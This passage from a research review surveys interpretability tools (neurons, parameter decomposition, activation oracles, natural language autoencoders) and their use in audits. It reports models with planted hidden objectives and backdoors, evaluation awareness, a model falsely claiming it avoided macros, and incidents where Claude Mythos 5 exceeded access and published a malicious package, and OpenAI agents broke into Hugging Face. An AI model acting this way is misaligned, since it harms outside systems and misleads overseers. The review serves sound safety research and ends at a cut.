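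Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron firing in many unrelated contexts, as long as what it adds each time makes sense as one concept. The count could also miss some cases, because the lens can only identify concepts that have a one-word name.

They also tested two other objections to neurons. One is that representations change from layer to layer, so the outputs of neurons in layers 10 and 20 could not be interpreted in the same terms. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. This was true, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related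 to the fact, so the fact was still readable. If the fact is who wrote the fourth Gospel, the neurons might include ones for the Gospels, apostles and the name John.

The practical results in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* look much like those for SAEs. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Their advantage over an SAE is that they come with the model and need no further training. They also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods the researchers tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

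### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model has to keep at each token.

The share falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family it goes from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons in the model grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number it needs grows about twentyfold. The same thing happened, less steeply, in the other three families of dense models, meaning those without experts:

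| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These shares are also well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because their figure excludes the tested model's shared expert, which works on every token and which they left whole. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss.

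Expert neurons look unusually selective, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them, so some of this apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not apply there.

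The post's evidence does not fully support its title. Every neuron could still have a clear meaning even if a model needs 286,000 of them per token, and the group has yet to publish the labelling study that would test Cammarata's 90%. The post does show how long a full explanation in terms of neurons would be. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 latents active per token, less than a thousandth of the 286,000 neurons, though it achieved this by leaving a fifth of the MLPs' output unexplained. An explanation of a single behaviour can involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

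### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to accept much of this without giving up superposition. She believes a well-trained transformer using most of its capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

Her main reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that the stream has to compress much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons per entry. A single layer has 14,336 neurons, or 3.5 per entry. The toy experiments also support her view, since training on squared error produced shared storage but not shared computation.

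A fact doesn't need its own neuron if a combination of several neurons can represent it, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest. A hundred neurons with clear meanings give 161,700 different groups of three. Neurons could therefore still serve as the units of analysis even though language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons.

If Linsefors is right, transcoders would lose much of their purpose, since they are meant to replace MLP neurons with something more readable. SAEs and other methods for the residual stream would still be useful, because a stream with 4,096 entries would hold far more than 4,096 features. Cammarata's essay and the older theory would then conflict only about neurons, not about the stream.

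Researchers do disagree on this point. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published three months before Shone and Dunlap's posts, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still assume that neurons are polysemantic and that each contributes to several features depending on context. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the neuron that writes "John" has two meanings judged by its inputs but only one judged by its output. Even with a shared definition, researchers could find very different shares of arbitrary mixtures, and no published comparison has applied the same definition and threshold to neurons, SAE latents and transcoder latents in one large model. Templeton and colleagues compared random latents with random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the latents much easier to interpret. Neurons could still be mostly readable, but the result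 counts somewhat against the view that dictionaries were a detour.

Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, the weights between them would still be a problem. The direct effect of one neuron on a later one depends on their virtual weight, which is the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Because the neurons share only 4,096 dimensions, almost none of these pairs have a virtual weight of exactly zero. Many of the connections are therefore accidental interference, useless or harmful to the model. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights between transcoder latents went unused over millions of tokens because the two latents were never active together. To study the problem in a simpler model, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each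 of its virtual weights by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. Instead of splitting an activation into directions, it splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025, and their method writes a matrix W as

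W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the input extends along v_c and writes that amount of u_c. An earlier version by Braun and colleagues made every piece as large as the whole network, which required far too much compute for a language model.

A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. For example, a matrix that doubles every two-dimensional vector is the sum of one piece that doubles the first coordinate and another that doubles the second. It is also the sum of a piece that reads and writes along (1, 1) and another that reads and writes along (1, −1). Suppose the model's inputs are always either (1, 0), for cats, or (0, 1), for dogs. With the first split, a cat input needs only one piece, which gives (2, 0). With the second, it needs both pieces, which give (1, 1) and (1, −1) and add up to (2, 0). The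 first split is better because it uses fewer pieces per input.

Training finds such splits by shrinking pieces at random and penalising any change in the model's output. For each input, a small helper network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount, so a low score avoids the penalty only if the output doesn't depend on that piece. A further penalty on the total importance favours explanations with few pieces. An SAE has no comparable check during training, since it only has to rebuild activations and can include directions that the model never uses.

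The method applies to attention matrices as readily as to MLPs, and it may matter most for attention. In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he expects researchers to end up with one tool for finding multidimensional features in the residual stream and to use parameter decomposition for attention. He expects them to need little extra machinery for MLPs, which he considers fairly sparse and tractable already.

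The most direct evidence on the neuron dispute in language models comes from Linsefors, who reports that VPD, a newer version of the method, found fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs ran many more mechanisms than they have neurons, as superposition would allow, one would expect more pieces than neurons. But the method may undercount mechanisms. Its penalty on the number of pieces favors merging two mechanisms that usually work together, and a mechanism that the model uses once in a million tokens affects the average loss so little that training could fail to give it its own piece.

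## Models trained to describe activations in words

Several groups have trained language models to take an activation as input and describe its contents in sentences. By contrast, a lens returns a list of words, and a sparse autoencoder or a set of neurons returns a list of units that someone still has to label and combine. Anyone can read the descriptions, but the model that writes them is as opaque as the model it describes, so researchers need other ways to check whether they are true.

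### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) train a copy of the model under study, called the decoder, to answer questions about the model's activations. To get activations about which they already know the answers, they put an instruction in front of an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" They save the activations from layer 15 and feed them to the decoder with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" They train the decoder to answer "Like a pirate." The data set has 16,732 such examples.

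A decoder could pass this test by finding the word "pirate" in the activations. Pan and colleagues therefore left out the activations on the instruction in part of the data. They supplied only those on the question about the sky, which contain information that attention heads have carried over from the instruction. They then hid the persona of one of 25 scientists in the system prompt. Given only the activations on the user's messages, the decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation.

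Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their models on a wider mixture of about a million examples. In one task, the model received the activations on up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict the tokens just before or after them, so any text could supply the answers. They tested the oracles on 20 "Taboo" models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model, but they named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

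Researchers can only train an oracle on answers they know. They know the persona because they wrote the instruction, and the neighbouring tokens because they have the text. Nobody has activations labelled with a model's unstated plans, so an oracle's answers about plans depend on how well it generalises from questions about text.

Such training also allows two shortcuts. The oracle can roughly reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion, or it can answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a common set of factual questions could not rule out either shortcut. A LatentQA decoder for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same share as the ordinary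 model when given only the text.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the target model, but not the decoder, on facts about invented people. The decoder gave the right country 72% of the time when the facts matched what someone might guess from a person's name, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. The researchers also taught the facts to the decoder but not to the target. The decoder should then have scored zero, but it gave the facts it had learned in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Each question had few possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but even those came from the decoder's own knowledge.

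Broader training helps somewhat. On a similar test with shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while untrained copies of the open models managed about 5%. The oracles were never trained to express doubt, and they answer confidently even when they are guessing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that they performed at or near chance on three tasks where text inversion could not help. When asked to predict the answer to a sum before the model wrote it, the oracle gave the same handful of numbers regardless of the problem. A forum version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports an AUC of 0.55 for predicting which of two answers the model was about to give, where 0.5 is chance.

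### A description that has to rebuild the activation

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a training signal that needs no known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target model:

1. The describing model (the "activation verbalizer") receives a single activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
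2. The rebuilding model (the "activation reconstructor") reads only that description. It is cut off at the layer h came from, and a learned linear map with a bias turns its last vector into an estimate ĥ.

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. The loss is the average of |h − ĥ|², and they report it as variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation.

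At first, the describing model writes nonsense because it hasn't been trained to read a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The describing model learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the rebuilding model learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the rebuilt activations explain about 30 to 40% of the variance in the originals. At this stage, the descriptions imitate Opus 4.5's guesses about which features a model might be using.

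The next stage uses reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error, instead of training by imitation. In the version for open models, the describing model writes several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. The rebuilding model also learns to reconstruct the original activations from the new descriptions. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLAs in the study explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

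Descriptions that score 0.7 can still miss a lot, because the score is an average over very different texts. Suppose activations vary by 1.0 across all texts but only by 0.1 across versions of one maths problem with different numbers. An error of 0.3 is then three times the variation between the versions, so the descriptions could score 0.7 without reflecting the numbers in the problem.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew something the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but can't show that an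 NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss measures only how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. If the describing model wrote "banana" whenever a user was angry, and the rebuilding model learned to turn "banana" into the right activation, both would score perfectly. Copying out the input would also score well, because the rebuilding model is a copy of the target model and could compute much the same activation from the same text.

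The warm start gives the describing model a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they cannot fully copy the many training texts that are longer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before giving them to the rebuilding model. These changes would have destroyed a code that relied on odd word choices, but the variance explained fell only slightly. The writing did get steadily worse during training, however, and they think a hidden code would probably appear with enough training.

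A more immediate problem is that descriptions can partly copy the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B. In one variant, which reads the activations on 12 consecutive tokens, the descriptions shared runs of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. The paper also tested a rebuilding model trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, while the full 12-token NLA explained about 0.8. Much of a good score can therefore come from the words just before the activation, even if the description doesn't explain what the model is doing with them.

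*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. It cites Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method. Given one of Chalnev's descriptions, the rebuilding model picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. The code only has to distinguish one activation from another, and a false description can do that as well as a true one.

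### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

The rebuilding model also makes it possible to test a description by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet from the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a line ending in "grab it" leads to one ending in "rabbit". At the line break between them, the NLA for Opus 4.6 mentioned rabbits as a likely ending. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the rebuilding model and took the difference:

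Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

They rescaled this vector and added it to the residual stream at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked in roughly half of the attempts, and in others the model wrote odd lines, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the rhyme planning.

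The vector might make the word "mouse" more likely wherever someone adds it. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did, although the edit did not name any answer. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

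Both experiments are better evidence about the rebuilding model than about the describing model. They show that the rebuilding model can turn words into directions that the target model uses. Making the same edits in a description of an unrelated passage would be a useful control. If the resulting vector also changed the rhyme, the original description would have contributed little to the effect.

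### False claims about the text

One description of the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but the prompt contains nothing like it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as an example of a hallucination. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. The NLAs' rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training.

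The NLA's claims about themes are more reliable than its claims about details. Given a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, it might identify the subject correctly but name a chronicle or king that the passage never mentions. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

The researchers also described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims made at the final token were more likely to be true if they appeared at earlier ones too. This makes sense if the invented details are partly random, since each description is a fresh attempt while the subject of the text stays the same. But if the theme suggests the same wrong detail every time, the error will recur too. Judging claims by repetition can also count against true ones that appear only briefly. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Taboo models, the descriptions revealed the secret word far more often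 at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else.

The model that rebuilds activations from their descriptions provides a weaker check on whether the claims in a description are true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the errors through training. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and several possible continuations, and reward descriptions whose claims matched them. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward described a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but gives little information. Using the reward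 only for the last 50 of 550 training steps made the claims considerably more accurate and the text only slightly vaguer.

These checks all concern claims about the text. The reward in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment leaves out claims about the model's inner state, because the judge has nothing to compare them with. An NLA could therefore become accurate about the text while remaining unreliable about the model's inner state.

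### Reading the activation or guessing from the theme

A describing model is a capable language model, so once it recognises the topic of a text, it can add details that usually go with that topic but aren't in the activation. If an activation shows only that the text is a maths problem about a quadratic equation, "the model is applying the quadratic formula" is a reasonable guess, whether or not the target model is doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They still give an NLA's description more weight than an oracle's answer, because an NLA isn't given a question that could suggest an answer. They also suspect that an NLA, which sees only one activation, is less able to make extra inferences than the target model answering a follow-up question about the whole text.

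Secrets learned in fine-tuning are the clearest test, because they can't be guessed from the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to several Taboo models that share a base model and receive identical prompts, so any difference at the prompt tokens must come from the fine-tuned weights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and has an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models, even though the NLA had been trained for the original model. On the harder task of detecting models that had become broadly misaligned, the method outperformed a baseline without access to activations but did worse than the best methods for comparing models.

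Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but does not report. They gave Qwen3-8B a blog post, an extract from an old book or an essay by a learner of English, and asked for the author's age group, the book's period or the writer's native language. They asked in 32 ways, and for almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The describing model began as a copy of Qwen, so it probably did not just recover the text and guess better, though its training may have improved its guessing. The advantage may also be limited to weaker models, because Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less room for an NLA to improve accuracy.

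They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Training can replace information that helps an auditor with information that is more useful for rebuilding the activation. Mossing also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

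NLAs do worst at explaining why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the original transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with or without help from an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

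The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour. But NLA descriptions linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models given secrets through fine-tuning, including one in which NLAs helped an automated auditor find a hidden motive. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests a reason for the difference: a monitor that reads activations can do better than one that reads the transcript only when the activations contain something the transcript does not. A secret word meets that condition, but the names of a function's parameters are already in the transcript, and Opus 4.8 had to work out whether they mattered.

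## Audits and investigations of frontier models

An audit of a language model is a search for behaviour or goals that its developers did not intend. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so auditors can't tell how many they have missed. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a fault.

### A planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up the best-known exercise of this kind, an auditing game. Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained in two stages. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a research paper supposedly from the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models (the networks that score a model's answers during training) share 52 preferences, including harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and harmful ones, such as a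 dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the target without knowing anything about its training. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts meant to provoke revealing behaviour.

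The SAEs' contribution is hard to separate from that of the data. In an automated version of the game, Bricken and others found that AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may mainly be a complicated way to search the training data here.

The researchers ran the game again with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE on generic text without the invented documents. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could always prompt the target, and the researchers varied its other tools. To succeed, it had to establish that the target's odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models,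 not just list the habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable gain |
| First stage only | No gain, because searching alone worked well | No reliable gain |
| Both stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

Agents that could search only the first stage did better than agents that could search everything. The agents seemed to expect the cause to lie in the later training, so those that could search it looked there and missed the Oxford documents. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for flaws in reward models. When agents succeeded with the NLA, they typically asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that labelled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The NLA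 did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

Some features of the test favoured the NLA. Its describing model started as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the Oxford documents too. A description could therefore come from the describing model's memory instead of the activation. An auditor who only wants to uncover the secret may not mind, but that possibility weakens any claim about what the target was computing at that token. The researchers also knew which layer to read, because earlier work on this target had located the relevant latents. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The researchers also changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought those rules had undervalued.

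Other tools also detect planted faults. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please flawed reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned open models with the same neuron in the original models. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when a prompt contains a trigger.

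Researchers deliberately trained a narrow fault into each of these targets. A fault that arises by accident may leave a weaker trace, and the auditor may not recognise it as a fault.

### Faults in models before release

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this during the pre-release audit. In one transcript, NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the first plausible hint of Russian in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

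They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. References to the new language appeared in the NLA's descriptions long before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The early references therefore cannot be explained by the NLA simply mentioning foreign languages a lot.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, which would train the model to guess this way. They later found training data that matched this description.

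This is the strongest case from a real audit, because the descriptions led to a prediction that people could check without an NLA. Proving that these examples were the only cause would require retraining the model without them and seeing whether the switching stopped.

In tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what its software tools returned. In one case, researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph provided a partial check, which supported this account. Latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

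The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the conflicting answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive anyone. The graph confirms where the answer came from but doesn't test this interpretation.

The evidence is weaker in a case from Claude Mythos Preview. The model was instructed to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and wrote that it had not. NLA descriptions presented the false statement as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The transcript shows that the statement is false, but only the descriptions support the motive. A habit of restating instructions as if they had been followed, for example, would produce the same text.

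### Evaluation awareness that a model does not voice

Developers test models for misconduct before release, and the results are informative only if the models behave the same way in use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. Developers mainly detect this recognition when the model mentions it in its output, but a model could represent that it is being tested without mentioning it.

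In the blackmail scenario described earlier, for example, Opus 4.6 did not resort to blackmail, and in one transcript its reasoning contained no mention of a possible test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Because nobody can directly observe whether the model took the scenario for a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure by changing conditions that should make this recognition more or less likely and seeing whether the measure rose or fell as expected. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language model judged that any of the descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the automated judge agreed with them on 97%.

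They first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged two (4%) of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion.

Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so a judge that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. Two out of 50 is also a rough estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%. Tests that score just above 5% are therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

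They also tested the measure by making tests more realistic. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests, for example by turning an exam question about identifying a compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it. Measured awareness was never higher on the rewritten prompts and was often lower, though several of the differences were within the noise. Unlike the comparison with real traffic, this one keeps the task roughly the same. But it still changes the text, so a describing model that recognised the style of an exam might write "evaluation" even if the target model had not recognised it.

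In a third experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the activations using steering vectors. They built these vectors from the difference between activations on a prompt that mentions testing and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding the vectors raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. The NLA therefore responds to something in the activations. But the vectors come from text about testing, so an NLA that detected only the topic of testing would give the same results.

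Together, the three experiments make it likely that the measure tracks real differences in awareness. They don't calibrate it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than the model voiced, partly because of sampling. If the signs of awareness covered 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, 50 random tokens would include at least one of them only 18% of the time. But sampling can't explain why the descriptions showed no awareness even at tokens right next to where the model voiced it.

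*Verbalizable Representations* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout during tests of misconduct, and that removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. Good behaviour in a test can therefore depend partly on the model representing the situation as unreal. The size of the effect doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the intervention puts the model in a state it may never enter on its own. The fairest control is to remove other representations of similar strength, since any damage to the model might change its behaviour.

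### Investigations after an incident

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its environment a simulation.

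In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted that the models believed this. It withdrew the claim in a later assessment, saying it should not have inferred so much about beliefs from the models' own statements. Internal readouts ought to help with this kind of question. The investigators used NLAs and the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. NLAs can invent details and the lens gives only single words, so the investigators treated a concept as meaningful evidence when it appeared in the output of both tools.

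The readouts "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. For an internal research model involved in another incident, they weakly suggested that it had rationalised the evidence in order to continue its task. Anthropic trusted the readouts less than the written reasoning and the models' answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have less experience interpreting readouts.

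Experiments with the transcripts provided better evidence. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output from the incident separately, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations that acknowledged the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the out-of-scope actions about 45% of the time. When a message stated outright that the host was live, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

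These experiments show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and that weaker signs did not stop it. These findings make up most of Anthropic's conclusion and do not depend on the internal readouts. The readouts add a hint about what the model represented while it acted, which editing a transcript cannot reveal.

Anthropic's pre-release audit gave no warning of behaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. A better interpretability tool would not have made up for the missing test, because auditors can read a model's activations only on the prompts they run.

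According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise more often that they are in a test.

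Anthropic's own replication of the PyPI scenario leaves the same question open. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The NLA measure has no absolute scale, so it can't settle the dispute by itself. A more direct test would be to suppress the representations of being tested in both old and new models and see whether the gap between them remains.

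Investigators of another incident seem not to have examined the models' activations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of activations or interpretability in the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator. He had already found none in OpenAI's own report. METR could not even query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers. A word search can't prove that nobody examined the activations, but any such work did not inform the published findings.

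OpenAI also said that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, reading text would have been enough to detect it. But when Anthropic applied new monitors of written reasoning to its own incidents, they missed Mythos 5's, though they caught the others it tested. Monitors that read activations are worth running mainly for incidents that monitors of written reasoning miss.

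### System cards and monitors in production

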